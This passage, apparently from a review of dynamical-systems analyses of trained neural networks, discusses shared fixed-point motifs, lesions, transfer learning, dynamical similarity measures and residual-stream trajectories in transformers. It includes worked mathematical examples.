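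The network receives the same inputs in the context and memory periods, so its fixed points must also be the same. Because the state starts from a different place in each period, it stays at the central fixed point during the context period and on the ring, which stores the memory, during the memory period. The same input can therefore support two functions in different regions of state space.

While the network stores a direction, the ring lies in dimensions that the output weights don't transmit, so the network doesn't respond. When the fixation input drops to zero, the ring tilts into dimensions that do affect the output, and the network responds.

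There might instead have been two rings, one for memory and one for the response. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues used input interpolation, which changes one input gradually into another:

u(α) = (1 − α)u_memory + αu_response.

They increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at every step. Each time they found an approximate ring, and its position shifted gradually as α increased. They concluded that a single ring performs both functions.

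### Why a smooth path counts as reuse

A little calculus shows what such a path establishes. Let F(h, u) be the rate of change of the state, J its sensitivity to the state and B its sensitivity to the input. A fixed point h* satisfies F(h*, u) = 0. If it still does so as α changes, then

dh*/dα = −J⁻¹B(u₂ − u₁),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two inputs. As long as J has no zero eigenvalue, this equation gives the fixed point a definite speed and direction, so a small change in the input moves it a small distance. It can appear, vanish or merge with another only where an eigenvalue reaches zero. A smooth path therefore identifies which fixed point under the second input corresponds to a given one under the first. A fixed point can also survive but lose its stability, so Driscoll and colleagues tracked the eigenvalues as well as the positions.

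The calculation does not apply to individual points on a ring, because the ring has an eigenvalue close to zero along its length. Small changes in the input can create or remove points on it, so one has to follow the whole ring.

For example, in the one-unit network from the first section, the lower attractor moves smoothly from −1.915 to about −1.35 as the input rises from 0 to 0.4, so two tasks with these inputs could share it. The attractor vanishes when the input reaches about 0.53, so tasks with inputs of 0 and 1 could not share it.

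A smooth path is only part of the evidence, since the network also has to use the fixed points at both ends. To check this, Driscoll and colleagues ran the network and looked for the fixed point closest to its state at the end of the period. They counted a motif as shared if this point stayed in roughly the same place with roughly the same dynamics around it.

### MemoryPro and MemoryAnti

The next network learned both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, which require opposite responses to the same stimulus. Halfway between the two tasks, both rule inputs are 0.5, a combination that never occurred in training.

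Driscoll and colleagues found two stable fixed points in the stimulus period, with an unstable one between them, at every step of the interpolation. The unstable point moves smoothly as the rule input changes, and the network's state moves away from it towards one stable point in MemoryPro and the other in MemoryAnti. After the stimulus period, both tasks use the same ring to remember and to respond, and the network reverses its answer in MemoryAnti by arriving at a different place on the ring.

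The two tasks therefore produce opposite responses to a stimulus without any bifurcation. The fixed points show that the state has entered another basin of the same landscape (the whole pattern of fixed points and flow under a given input). Someone who saw only the behaviour, or only the final state, might wrongly infer that the network had switched to a different mechanism.

To test whether small networks share fixed points because they have too few units for separate ones, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise in their inputs or units. These networks also shared motifs, although the arrangement of the fixed points differed between networks. A shortage of units is therefore unlikely to explain the sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that it reflects the overlap between the tasks, and that training by gradient descent may also contribute.

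### A shared boundary and a broken path

Among the 15 tasks, ReactCategoryPro and ReactCategoryAnti are the clearest example of sharing in the stimulus period. Both divide the circle of directions into two halves. In ReactCategoryPro, the network responds if both stimuli fall in the same half, and in ReactCategoryAnti, it responds if they fall in different halves. Both tasks require it to classify the first stimulus.

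In both tasks, the network's state started the stimulus period in nearly the same place and then moved in similar directions. When Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between the rule inputs for a given stimulus, the stable and unstable fixed points moved along smooth paths. They focused on the unstable point closest to the state's final position. This point pushed the state away from the category boundary, and its largest eigenvalue hardly changed between the two tasks. Afterwards, the network stored the category at the same two point attractors in both tasks. The ring was unnecessary because the exact direction of the first stimulus no longer mattered.

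DelayAnti and ReactPro gave the opposite result. The network's state started the stimulus period in different places for the two tasks and followed paths in mostly separate subspaces. During interpolation, the relevant fixed point jumped, and the largest eigenvalue crossed the stability threshold. The tasks differ in the direction and timing of the response, and ReactPro requires the network to respond during the stimulus period. This result shows that the method does not find shared motifs everywhere, but we can't determine from this pair which of these differences accounts for the separate dynamics.

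The jump alone is also ambiguous. For this pair, Driscoll and colleagues analysed the fixed point nearest the state's final position, and which point is nearest can change even if none disappears. In the MemoryPro and MemoryAnti network, for example, the state moves to a different stable point although both points exist throughout. The change in stability makes a bifurcation between DelayAnti and ReactPro more plausible, but a switch from a stable point to a neighbouring unstable one could produce the same change.

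A genuine bifurcation would not prove that two tasks share nothing either, because interpolation tries only the straight path between their inputs. Consider a system with two adjustable inputs, a and b:

dx/dt = a + bx − x³.

Suppose b = 1 in both tasks, while a = −1 in the first and a = 1 in the second. The only attractor is at x = −1.325 in the first task and at x = 1.325 in the second. If a rises steadily while b stays at 1, the lower attractor vanishes at a ≈ 0.385 and the state jumps to the upper one. But one can also lower b to −1, raise a from −1 to 1 and then return b to 1. Along this route the system always has exactly one fixed point, which remains stable and moves smoothly from −1.325 to 1.325.

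Driscoll and colleagues claim that two tasks share a motif if the straight path is smooth, but they acknowledge that a broken path does not prove the opposite, since nobody could check every alternative. If any smooth path counted as proof of sharing, the attractors for two opposite answers in the example would be classed as a single part. The straight path is a convention, but some restriction on the path is needed for "shared" to exclude anything.

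### The variance matrix

Interpolation compares two tasks at a time, so to compare all 15, Driscoll and colleagues adapted a measure used by Yang's group. They computed the variance of each unit's activity across stimuli in each period of each task, leaving out the context period, when activity varied little. They then divided each unit's variances by that unit's largest one. The result is a matrix with a row for each task period and a column for each unit. If a unit's largest variance was 0.10, its entry for that period would be 1, and its entry for a period with a variance of 0.02 would be 0.2.

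Grouping similar rows and columns produced blocks in which one cluster of units was active across several related task periods. The memory periods of tasks that store a direction formed one block. Response periods formed two blocks, because responding immediately to a new stimulus requires different computations from responding from memory. Yang's group had averaged over whole trials, which would hide such differences.

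Driscoll and colleagues repeated the analysis with 48 combinations of design choices, such as the type of recurrent network, the activation function and the initial weights, and trained three networks for each combination. The trained networks grouped task periods in similar ways, and their groupings were less similar to those of untrained networks. The untrained networks received the same inputs, so the inputs alone do not explain how the trained networks grouped the periods.

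The matrix is indirect evidence of shared dynamics, because two tasks could use the same units for different computations. Driscoll and colleagues therefore used interpolation to confirm shared dynamics in selected cases. The two category tasks shared a pair of point attractors, and IntegrationModality1 and IntegrationModality2 shared a ring.

Three tasks (ReactAnti, ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample) had periods that did not group with any others. Driscoll and colleagues infer that these tasks have motifs of their own. Mostly the same tasks stood out across network designs. A componential description can include parts that serve only one task, but the more of them it includes, the less it simplifies compared with describing each task separately.

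The degree of sharing also varied continuously. For each pair of tasks, Driscoll and colleagues compared the distance between the network's states at the end of the context period with the difference in their directions of movement once the stimulus appeared. In tasks with similar computations, the states tended to start closer together and move in more similar directions, but the pairs did not fall into separate shared and unshared groups. A list of distinct motifs is therefore partly a simplification, since two tasks without a common fixed point might still use similar dynamics nearby.

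### When clusters of units disappear

Networks with the tanh function, whose units can have positive or negative activity, did not have clear blocks in their variance matrices, but they did group the same task periods together. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that these networks contain similar clusters that are not aligned with individual units.

They explain the difference by interference. If two motifs might disturb each other, it helps to place them in orthogonal subspaces. Two patterns of activity a and b are orthogonal if

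a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0.

If no activity can be negative, every term in this sum must be zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. With negative activity, terms can cancel. For example, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal although each uses both units, and silencing either unit would damage both patterns. The activity of softplus units never reaches exactly zero, but the penalty on activity during training pushes it towards zero when the units are not needed.

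This account predicts that networks with non-negative units will have distinct groups of units even if those units saturate. The rectified tanh, one of the functions tested, is both non-negative and saturating. Driscoll and colleagues report sparse matrices for non-negative functions in general, but Yang and colleagues found few clusters with the rectified tanh. The two studies used different measures, stimuli and penalties, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they leave some doubt about whether non-negativity is enough to produce distinct groups.

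Evidence of shared subspaces in the tanh networks does not show that these networks have physical modules. Lesioning any group of units would probably affect many tasks, so someone who relied on lesions alone might conclude that the network had no parts.

### Lesions

In a softplus network of 128 units trained on all 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues silenced clusters of units throughout a trial and searched again for fixed points. They report six examples.

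| Silenced units | Example that depends on them | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | Response period of MemoryPro | Stimulus period of MemoryPro |
| Anti stimulus | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Modality 1 | IntegrationModality1 | IntegrationModality2 |
| Modality 2 | IntegrationModality2 | IntegrationModality1 |
| Category memory | ReactCategoryPro | IntegrationModality1 |
| Continuous memory | IntegrationModality1 | ReactCategoryPro |

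After the delayed-response lesion, the state still moved to about the same fixed point when a stimulus appeared. But when it was time to respond, the ring hardly tilted towards the output directions, and the network performed badly. Silencing the anti-stimulus units disrupted MemoryAnti but barely moved the fixed points for MemoryPro.

The two memory lesions form a double dissociation, a kind of evidence that Guy van Orden and colleagues considered too weak to establish separate parts. But here one can also see which fixed points each lesion disturbs, and this evidence about the mechanism is stronger than a pattern of errors alone.

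The theory of threshold-linear networks helps explain why the effects were selective. In those networks, units that are silent at a fixed point cannot affect its position. If the anti-stimulus units are nearly silent during MemoryPro, removing them should leave its fixed points almost unchanged, even though every unit can connect to every other. Low variance does not guarantee silence, since a unit could have high but constant activity. The penalty on activity makes this less likely, because activity that brings no benefit still adds to the penalty.

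The evidence for the boundaries between clusters is weaker than the evidence that lesions have selective effects. The clustering method produces a tree in which groups divide into smaller groups, and the number of clusters depends on where one cuts the tree. Driscoll and colleagues used a standard score to choose the cut, but for each of the two memory lesions they silenced two adjacent clusters together. They call the cut arbitrary and describe the link between clusters and motifs as a limitation of their approach. The lesions show that some groups of units are necessary for some motifs, but they do not establish how many parts the network has.

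### Learning a new task through one input

If a network already has the necessary motifs, it should be able to learn a task that combines them without changing its internal connections. Driscoll and colleagues tested this with MemoryAnti, which combines the opposite response of DelayAnti with the memory requirement of MemoryPro. They trained five networks on each pre-training set of other tasks, then froze all the weights and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti. In a network of 256 units, the rule input is a vector of 256 numbers, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights.

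| Earlier training | Relevant motifs available | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti stimulus and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti stimulus and memory | About as fast and as accurate |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Failed or much slower |

The networks in the second and third rows had all learned two tasks, so the number of earlier tasks does not explain the difference between the rows. Only one group had learned to respond in the opposite direction, which may explain it. Interpolation supported this interpretation, because networks that had learned DelayAnti and MemoryPro reused fixed points from each task in the corresponding periods of MemoryAnti.

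The networks trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro are a harder case for the componential view. They still learned MemoryAnti, by developing a new motif for the stimulus period and reusing the old memory ring. Because their recurrent weights were frozen, the old weights must already have been able to produce the new motif, given a suitable input. A network can therefore use parts that it did not use in its earlier tasks.

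Driscoll and colleagues also held out each of the 15 tasks in turn. For nearly all of them, earlier training gave the network an advantage over one that learned the task from scratch with all its weights adjustable. Networks could not learn ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample, the two tasks that required matching or opposite directions across a pair of stimuli, as well through a rule input alone, as would be expected if these tasks need motifs that the others do not provide. ReactAnti also appeared to have a motif of its own, but networks learned it easily either way. How unusual a task looks in the variance matrix is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to learn from existing motifs.

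When the held-out task was ContextIntModality2, the network reused a fixed point from ContextIntModality1, shifted to suit the other modality. The network also stored the first stimulus on the same plane of fixed points in both tasks. A ring would not have been enough because the network had to remember the stimulus's strength as well as its direction.

Freezing the weights protects earlier tasks but prevents the network from learning new recurrent dynamics. *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* describes a less restrictive method, which preserves the dynamics in subspaces that earlier tasks use and directs conflicting dynamics for new tasks into orthogonal subspaces. Networks trained this way also reused dynamical structures for similar tasks, and this reuse made later learning faster.

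### How far the task set decides the answer

The 15 tasks suit a componential description unusually well because they combine a small number of operations, such as remembering, categorising and reversing a direction. The motifs largely match these operations. The experiment shows that a network can learn such structure without having it built into its connections, as it was in the modular system by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto described earlier. But it does not show how a network would divide up tasks whose components nobody had identified in advance.

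The inputs also suit fixed-point analysis because they stay constant within each period. No network developed a limit cycle on any of the tasks, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that the analysis may not capture tasks with precise timing or constantly changing inputs. A search for motifs based on fixed points could easily miss components that consist of moving trajectories.

Applying the results to brains adds uncertainty. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan asks what role motifs would play when an animal is in its home cage with no task to perform. Researchers also cannot search a brain for fixed points directly. They must first fit a model to its recorded activity, and according to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a model can reproduce recordings almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. An easier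 first step is to look for shared activity in animals that perform related tasks. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports an experiment on two monkeys trained to switch between three such tasks.

### Motifs as regions of one landscape

In an interview with The Transmitter, co-author David Sussillo compared motifs to kitchen tools, which a cook combines differently for different dishes. The comparison captures the reuse, but kitchen tools can be picked up separately, whereas fixed points for other tasks and periods often remain in a trained network's state space when the current task does not need them. During interpolation, Driscoll and colleagues found that several to hundreds of these other fixed points moved along with the relevant one.

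The other fixed points do not interfere, because the state stays closer to those that matter for the current task. The simplest example is the MemoryPro network, whose two functions use a waiting point and a memory ring that exist at the same time under the same input. Motifs are therefore regions of a single landscape. Inputs change its shape and help determine which region the state enters.

For someone who favours componential description, the persistence of unused fixed points is good evidence that motifs are real parts. The ring, for example, exists even when the network is not remembering anything. In the softplus networks, researchers can damage one region while leaving others mostly intact, and a new input can move the state through familiar regions in a new order. Describing MemoryAnti as an anti-stimulus motif followed by a memory ring also supports a useful prediction about which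 earlier tasks will help a network learn it.

A defender of systemic description can point out that all the regions belong to one set of equations. A rule input acts on the whole network and can move many fixed points at once. The current region also depends on where the previous period left the state, so predicting which motif will act next requires following the whole trajectory. Van Gelder's account of explanation by the shape of a trajectory applies here, even if parts of the landscape have recognisable functions. Some networks also developed a new anti-stimulus motif with frozen weights, which suggests that a network has no fixed inventory of parts, only the landscapes that its possible inputs can produce.

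Both sides can accept every measurement in the experiment, but they differ over how accurately known motifs predict what happens under a new input. If one could work out the new landscape from motifs found in other tasks, the componential description would provide most of the explanation. The motifs would only be useful labels for regions of the landscape if one still had to calculate it as a whole, with a fresh search for fixed points for each new input. The transfer experiment gives some support to the first possibility, but the right input was found by an optimiser rather than by a rule for combining motifs. Yang and colleagues had such a rule, adding and subtracting rule inputs, which worked for a remembered opposite response but failed for matching. Driscoll and colleagues leave open why it works when it does.

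## Comparisons between networks with different training and design

Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks in networks with different units and initial weights. But all the networks learned the same tasks by gradient descent, so the similarity could come from the tasks, the training method or something that all the designs have in common. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing networks that differ in only one of them.

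### Why networks share attractors

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, designed tasks that differ only in the dynamics they require. Each task has its own input and output channels, and every input is a series of pulses of varying size, but the output must behave differently between pulses. Holding one of two values usually produces two fixed points, holding the size of the last pulse produces a line attractor, and generating rhythms produces limit cycles.

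One study trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks in two settings, with only one task active on each trial. In the "gated" setting, training ignored the inactive task's output, while in the "orthogonal" setting that output had to stay at zero. Gated networks used overlapping attractors for the two tasks, and in nearly all of them a linear classifier could not separate the two tasks' activity. Orthogonal networks developed separate attractors. The architecture, the training method and the active task were the same in both settings, so the requirement on the inactive task's output caused the difference in attractors.

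For example, suppose the inputs of both tasks can push the self-exciting unit from the first section up or down, and both outputs read its value. The unit can then store a bit for whichever task is active, which is enough in the gated setting. It fails in the orthogonal setting because the unused output also follows the unit's activity. It would also fail if both tasks were active at once, since it can store only one bit.

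Turner and Barak call the tendency to form as few dynamical objects as the tasks allow a "simplicity bias", and trace it to the order in which attractors appear. At first, zero activity is the only stable state. Training then makes this state unstable in one direction, and a pair of stable points appears. Inputs from both tasks now lead to these points. If the outputs can use them to reduce the error on both tasks, there is little pressure to form others. When two one-bit tasks ran at the same time, the zero state later became unstable in a second direction, and the network ended up with four basins of attraction. With two to six such tasks, the number of unstable directions increased with the number of tasks in the orthogonal and simultaneous settings, but stayed at one in the gated setting.

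Networks can solve the gated tasks with either shared or separate attractors, but training from the usual starting point produces shared ones. When Turner and Barak took networks that had already developed separate attractors and retrained them in the gated setting with added noise, the attractors stayed separate.

Sharing can also leave no separate parts to describe. In another experiment, networks learned six tasks, each of which required a different function of the last pulse v, such as v, 1 − v or v². All six tasks used one line attractor, and their positions on it depended more on how steep the functions were than on their values. For v between 0 and 1, v is closer in value to v² than to 1 − v, with a mean squared difference of 1/30 compared with 1/3. But v and 1 − v are equally steep everywhere, so their tasks tend to occupy similar positions. Changing the sign of the output weights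 can turn a rising function into a falling one without changing the attractor.

Turner and Barak conclude that recurrent networks may not become modular without a specific incentive. The clusters that Driscoll and colleagues found are compatible with this conclusion, because their tasks required different operations and their training penalised activity. Reuse differs from modularity, since a network can reuse a single attractor for every task without being divided into parts by it.

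### Dynamical similarity analysis

Comparing trained networks is difficult because a unit in one network has no particular counterpart in another. In 2023, Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules by which the networks' activity changes. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*.

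1. Record each network's activity during the task, and keep the principal components that account for 99% of its variance.
2. Combine each state with earlier ones. A nonlinear system can look almost linear when one describes it with enough variables, and the past states supply the extra variables.
3. Fit a matrix A to each network that predicts the next combined state from the current one.
4. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes A₁ and CA₂C⁻¹ as similar as possible. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences that remain between their entries.

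Suppose one network's matrix shrinks activity to 0.9 of its size in one direction and to 0.5 in another at each step. A second network that does the same with the directions swapped is at distance zero from the first, since a reflection exchanges them. A third, which turns activity by 90° and shrinks it to 0.9 of its size at each step, is at a distance of about 1.64 from both, because no rotation or reflection can change an oscillation into plain decay.

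Two systems compute in the same way, on one standard definition, if they are topologically conjugate. This means that one can relabel the states of the first so that its trajectories become those of the second. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that DSA does not test for this. The correct relabelling may stretch or skew the state space, whereas DSA allows only rotations and reflections. Consider the matrices

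A₁ = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5] and A₂ = [0.9, 1; 0, 0.5],

where a semicolon separates the rows. A skewed change of coordinates turns one into the other, so the systems are conjugate, but their DSA distance is about 0.85. This distance does reflect a real difference. The first system shrinks every state at every step, while the second takes (0, 1) to (1, 0.5) and then to (1.4, 0.25) before the activity decays. Whether one should ignore such temporary growth depends on whether the network uses it.

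DSA can also make the opposite error and fail to distinguish systems that are not conjugate, because some of these have equivalent operators even with unlimited data. Godara and colleagues propose an alternative that considers only alignments that a relabelling of states could produce. In tests on a simple one-variable system, it identified equivalent versions that DSA missed. But they supplied it with a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and nobody would know such a family in advance for two trained networks.

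### When trained networks agree

Huang and colleagues used DSA to find out what makes independently trained networks more alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking position from velocity. Each condition had 50 networks that started from different random weights and reached a similar training error.

They measured disagreement, which they call degeneracy, in three ways. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference between the recurrent weights. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

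| As this increases | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | fall | rise | fall |
| Feature learning | fall | rise | rise |
| Network size | fall | fall | fall |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | fall | fall | fall |

"Feature learning" is how much training changes a network's initially random internal features. Huang and colleagues held it constant when they varied network size, because larger networks otherwise tend to learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics less alike.

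The task affects which dynamics appear. For example, when networks had to report the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign, they developed additional line attractors, and their dynamics became more similar across networks. This fits Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's proposed principle that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. But the networks' weights became less similar, even with units reordered to match as closely as possible. A component defined by its dynamics may therefore recur across networks even when no particular group of units or connections does.

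The networks never matched completely. To estimate how much of the distance between them was noise, Huang and colleagues split each network's trajectories into two sets and measured the distance between the sets. For the simplest bit-storing task, the 95% confidence interval for this distance was 0.011 to 0.013. Across tasks, distances between different networks averaged about ten times the noise.

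A DSA distance also summarizes the difference between two whole networks in one number. Two networks that share a ring attractor but reach it differently could have the same DSA distance as two that differ slightly everywhere. Averaging the distance over many pairs also hides whether the networks fall into groups. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a handful of solution types for each task, which often became visible only when the networks had to extrapolate. Networks can also be alike only in part. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and training objective developed different internal structures, but the population that produced the theta rhythm stayed relatively independent in most training runs.

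### Other solutions to the same task

Repeated training reveals only the solutions that training tends to find. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, looked for others by penalising similarity. They first train a reference network in the usual way, then train a second network to minimise

task error + λS,

where S is the fraction of the reference network's activity that a linear function of the second network's activity can predict. They leave out activity that drives the output, since both networks must produce the same answers. A third network has to differ from both of the others, and so on.

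The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the reference network, so it detects a copy of the reference network's solution even among large amounts of irrelevant activity. If it instead measured how well the reference network predicts the new one, the new network could keep the copy and lower the penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

Qian and Pehlevan tried this on three tasks and obtained two alternative networks for each. They compared these with 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights.

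| Task | Usual solution | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Add up one of two inputs, depending on context | Two line attractors | Oscillations, with no use of slow points to store the total |
| Store three bits | Eight stable fixed points | No stable points at the output states, or points there that are unstable |
| Remember an angle (MemoryPro) | Ring attractor | Rotating activity, in which the direction that encodes the angle also rotates |

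The ring attractor was one of the clearest motifs in the experiments by Driscoll and colleagues, but the rotating network shows that remembering an angle does not require one. The claim that the ring is the solution to MemoryPro is therefore too strong, although it may still hold for networks trained in the ordinary way. Gradient descent alone does not explain the ring, because it also produced the alternatives when the objective was changed.

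The alternatives differ from the usual solutions, since they succeed and fail under different conditions. Ordinary networks usually did better in conditions like those of training. But the first MemoryPro alternative did much better than ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, and much worse when the memory period was short. One of the alternatives for adding up inputs also did moderately better than ordinary networks when noise was high.

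These results do not favour systemic over componential description, because an oscillation that stores an angle could be a component that other tasks reuse. Qian and Pehlevan trained each network on a single task, so they could not test for such reuse.

### Why ordinary training favours persistent states

A later study by the same researchers suggests where the preference for attractors comes from. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analyse a linear network that receives a brief stimulus and has to reproduce its value after a delay τ. Its output at other times does not matter. Many networks can do this, so they ask which one has the lowest cost, where

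cost = total activity + λ × total squared weights.

When λ is large, the best network has one slowly decaying direction that holds the stimulus throughout the delay, much like a line attractor. When λ is small, the best networks are close to a chain. The stimulus passes through many directions in turn and grows on the way, so activity is high only near the response. The activity penalty of any solution is at least τ/N, where N is the number of units, and a chain can come within a constant factor of this limit.

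Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution like the first one. The persistent state therefore reflects both the demands of the task and a preference for small weights that comes with ordinary training. In nonlinear networks with two possible stimuli, a large λ also led to separate stable fixed points. Below a critical λ, these disappeared and the networks relied on transient trajectories.

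Low activity has a price. For a stimulus of size 1, let x(t) be the network's state and q(t) the sensitivity of the final output to a small push at time t. In the linear network, the product q(t) · x(t) equals 1 at every moment of the delay, because the state at any moment fully determines the output. If the state is small, the sensitivity must be large. Integrating over the delay gives

(total activity) × (total noise sensitivity) ≥ τ²,

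so a network that uses very little activity is necessarily vulnerable to noise.

Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce one signal from recordings of the mouse motor cortex during a memory task. The networks trained with noise and an intermediate penalty on activity best matched the brain data. In these networks, pushing the activity along directions that carried little of the variance could reverse the animal's simulated choice. An analysis that keeps only the largest principal components could miss such directions, as it would have missed the effect of "not" in the sentiment networks. DSA as Huang and colleagues applied it keeps 99% of the variance, so it is less likely to miss them, but it still could.

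### Pre-training and the type of attractor

A network's first training can also determine which attractors it has for later tasks. In *Implementing inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors*, Xu and Barak (2020) trained 512-unit networks to guide an agent to a reward in an arena of 15 by 15 cells. The agent could sense only the eight cells around it, and a context signal indicated which of two places held the reward.

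Xu and Barak first pre-trained the networks without any reward. As the agent wandered around arenas of different sizes, one group of networks learned mainly to output the agent's position, and another learned mainly to output which wall the agent had last encountered. Xu and Barak then froze the internal connections and trained only the output weights on seven versions of the navigation task.

A typical position network had a continuous attractor of roughly four sheets, one for each wall the agent might have met last, with position varying smoothly along each sheet. A typical wall network had four separate fixed points, one per wall, and no map of position. A typical network without pre-training had no slow points and relied on a short-lived memory.

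Position networks did better when bars or other obstacles appeared in random places, because the agent could find a new route to a known location. Wall networks did better when the arena was stretched, since a rule such as "go to the left wall, then turn" still works in a larger room. Both groups had the same architecture and final tasks, so neither factor determined the type of attractor. But freezing the connections also prevented the final tasks from changing the attractors. The experiment therefore shows that pre-training can determine the type of attractor, but not which attractors the networks would have developed if they had learned navigation from the start.

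### Networks with built-in modules

Xu and Barak also combined a position network and a wall network in one modular system, which performed better across both kinds of navigation task. The two modules had different attractors because the researchers had pre-trained them separately.

A designer can also build modules into the weights and let a context signal switch them on and off. Two copies of the self-exciting unit are enough to show how:

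dx/dt = −x + 2s₁ tanh(x)
dy/dt = −y + 2s₂ tanh(y).

The context sets the gains s₁ and s₂. At a gain of 1, each unit stores a bit as before. At 0.4, its feedback is too weak to sustain its activity, which decays to zero. The change happens at a gain of 0.5, where the two attractors merge with the unstable point between them. For a new task, adjusting only these two gains could then select which memories the network uses. The same method works for larger networks if each module is a low-rank part of the weight matrix and the context scales each part separately. Modules that share units can still interfere, because each unit's response depends on its total input.

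Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how strongly neurons respond to or influence one another, may play a comparable role in brains. According to Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 study, Julia Costacurta and colleagues also found the usual rotating ring for MemoryPro in recurrent networks with artificial neuromodulation.

The success of modular networks is not evidence that ordinary networks are modular. The modular navigation system shows that combining a continuous attractor with discrete ones can be useful. To establish that the division itself causes the improvement, researchers would also need to compare the system to an undivided network with the same number of units and the same amount of training. Even if the modular system clearly performed better, the comparison would not reveal how the undivided network works, since that network might perform worse because it had not formed modules.

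Researchers can investigate whether an ordinary network is modular by studying its internal dynamics with lesions, input interpolation and searches for fixed points. So far, the answer depends on the training conditions. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues developed motifs that researchers could disrupt selectively, whereas Turner and Barak's gated networks used one attractor for everything. Xu and Barak's position networks are somewhere in between, because they tracked both position and the last wall but stored them together on four sheets instead of in two separate memories.

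## Language models studied as trajectories

In a recurrent network, time is the sequence of steps at which the network updates its state. But most large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of different layers. To study a transformer's trajectory, researchers first have to decide what counts as time.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, its residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward network, the MLP, adds the result of processing each token separately. If h is the state before layer ℓ, the state after it is

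h + f_ℓ(h),

where the subscript shows that every layer has its own function. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. It adds the chosen token to the text and starts again.

### Layers, tokens and loops

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) distinguishes three "clocks" in a language model: depth, training and generation. Training changes the weights, so only depth and generation describe how a finished model computes. Looped models have another possible clock, because they pass their state through the same block of layers several times before producing a token.

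| Time axis | Same map at each step? | Full state | What "attractor" can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | No | Vectors of all tokens at one layer | A path that neighbouring paths approach |
| Generated tokens | Yes | The text so far | A passage that repeats |
| Loops | Yes, for a given prompt | Vectors of all tokens after one loop | A state or cycle that further loops preserve |

A state that layer 10 leaves unchanged may be far from any fixed point of layer 11, and after the last layer there are no more updates through which the state could converge. Researchers can at most look for the kind of stability that Laje and Buonomano trained into their handwriting network, in which a disturbed state returns to the trajectory it was following.

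A language model generates text by applying the same map repeatedly, but the state is the whole text so far, since attention can read any earlier token. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the text so far determines the next token. With this rule, a model that sees only the last L tokens, from a vocabulary of V, has at most V^L states, so it must eventually repeat itself. V^L is usually far too large for this argument to be useful in predicting repetition in a real text. But repetition can come much sooner. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that when language models repeatedly paraphrase a text, they settle into a cycle of versions.

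Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path through the layers vertical and the path from token to token horizontal.

### Rotations in the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, studied the vertical path in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They recorded the last token's vector before attention and before the MLP in every layer, for 1,000 passages from WikiText-2. This gave 64 "sublayers" with 4,096 numbers each. They call each number a unit.

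A unit's values at neighbouring sublayers were highly correlated across passages, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising because the architecture gives individual units no special role. But each sublayer adds its output to the unit's existing value, so the correlation should be high unless the additions are large. If an addition has half the standard deviation of the existing value and is independent of it, the correlation is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

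They then plotted each unit's activation against its gradient, the rate at which the activation changes from one sublayer to the next. The points traced loops, with a mean of 10.74 rotations per unit over the 64 sublayers. When they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each unit, the mean number of rotations was about zero. They compared the loops to unstable periodic orbits.

Shuffling the layers is a poor control here. If each activation keeps its gradient when the layers are reordered, the average rotation must be close to zero for any data, because every order is as likely as its reverse, which gives an equal rotation in the opposite direction. Shuffling also destroys the continuity that comes from adding small updates, so the comparison cannot distinguish rotation from smoothness.

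Some rotation is also built into the plot. An activation rises while its gradient is positive and falls while its gradient is negative, so any value that goes up and down moves clockwise. Suppose a unit's activation follows a random walk, changing by an independent Gaussian amount at each sublayer, and one estimates the gradient from the values on either side. The path then turns clockwise by an average of 90°/√2, or about 64°, per step. A path with 64 points has 62 turns, which add up to about 11 rotations.

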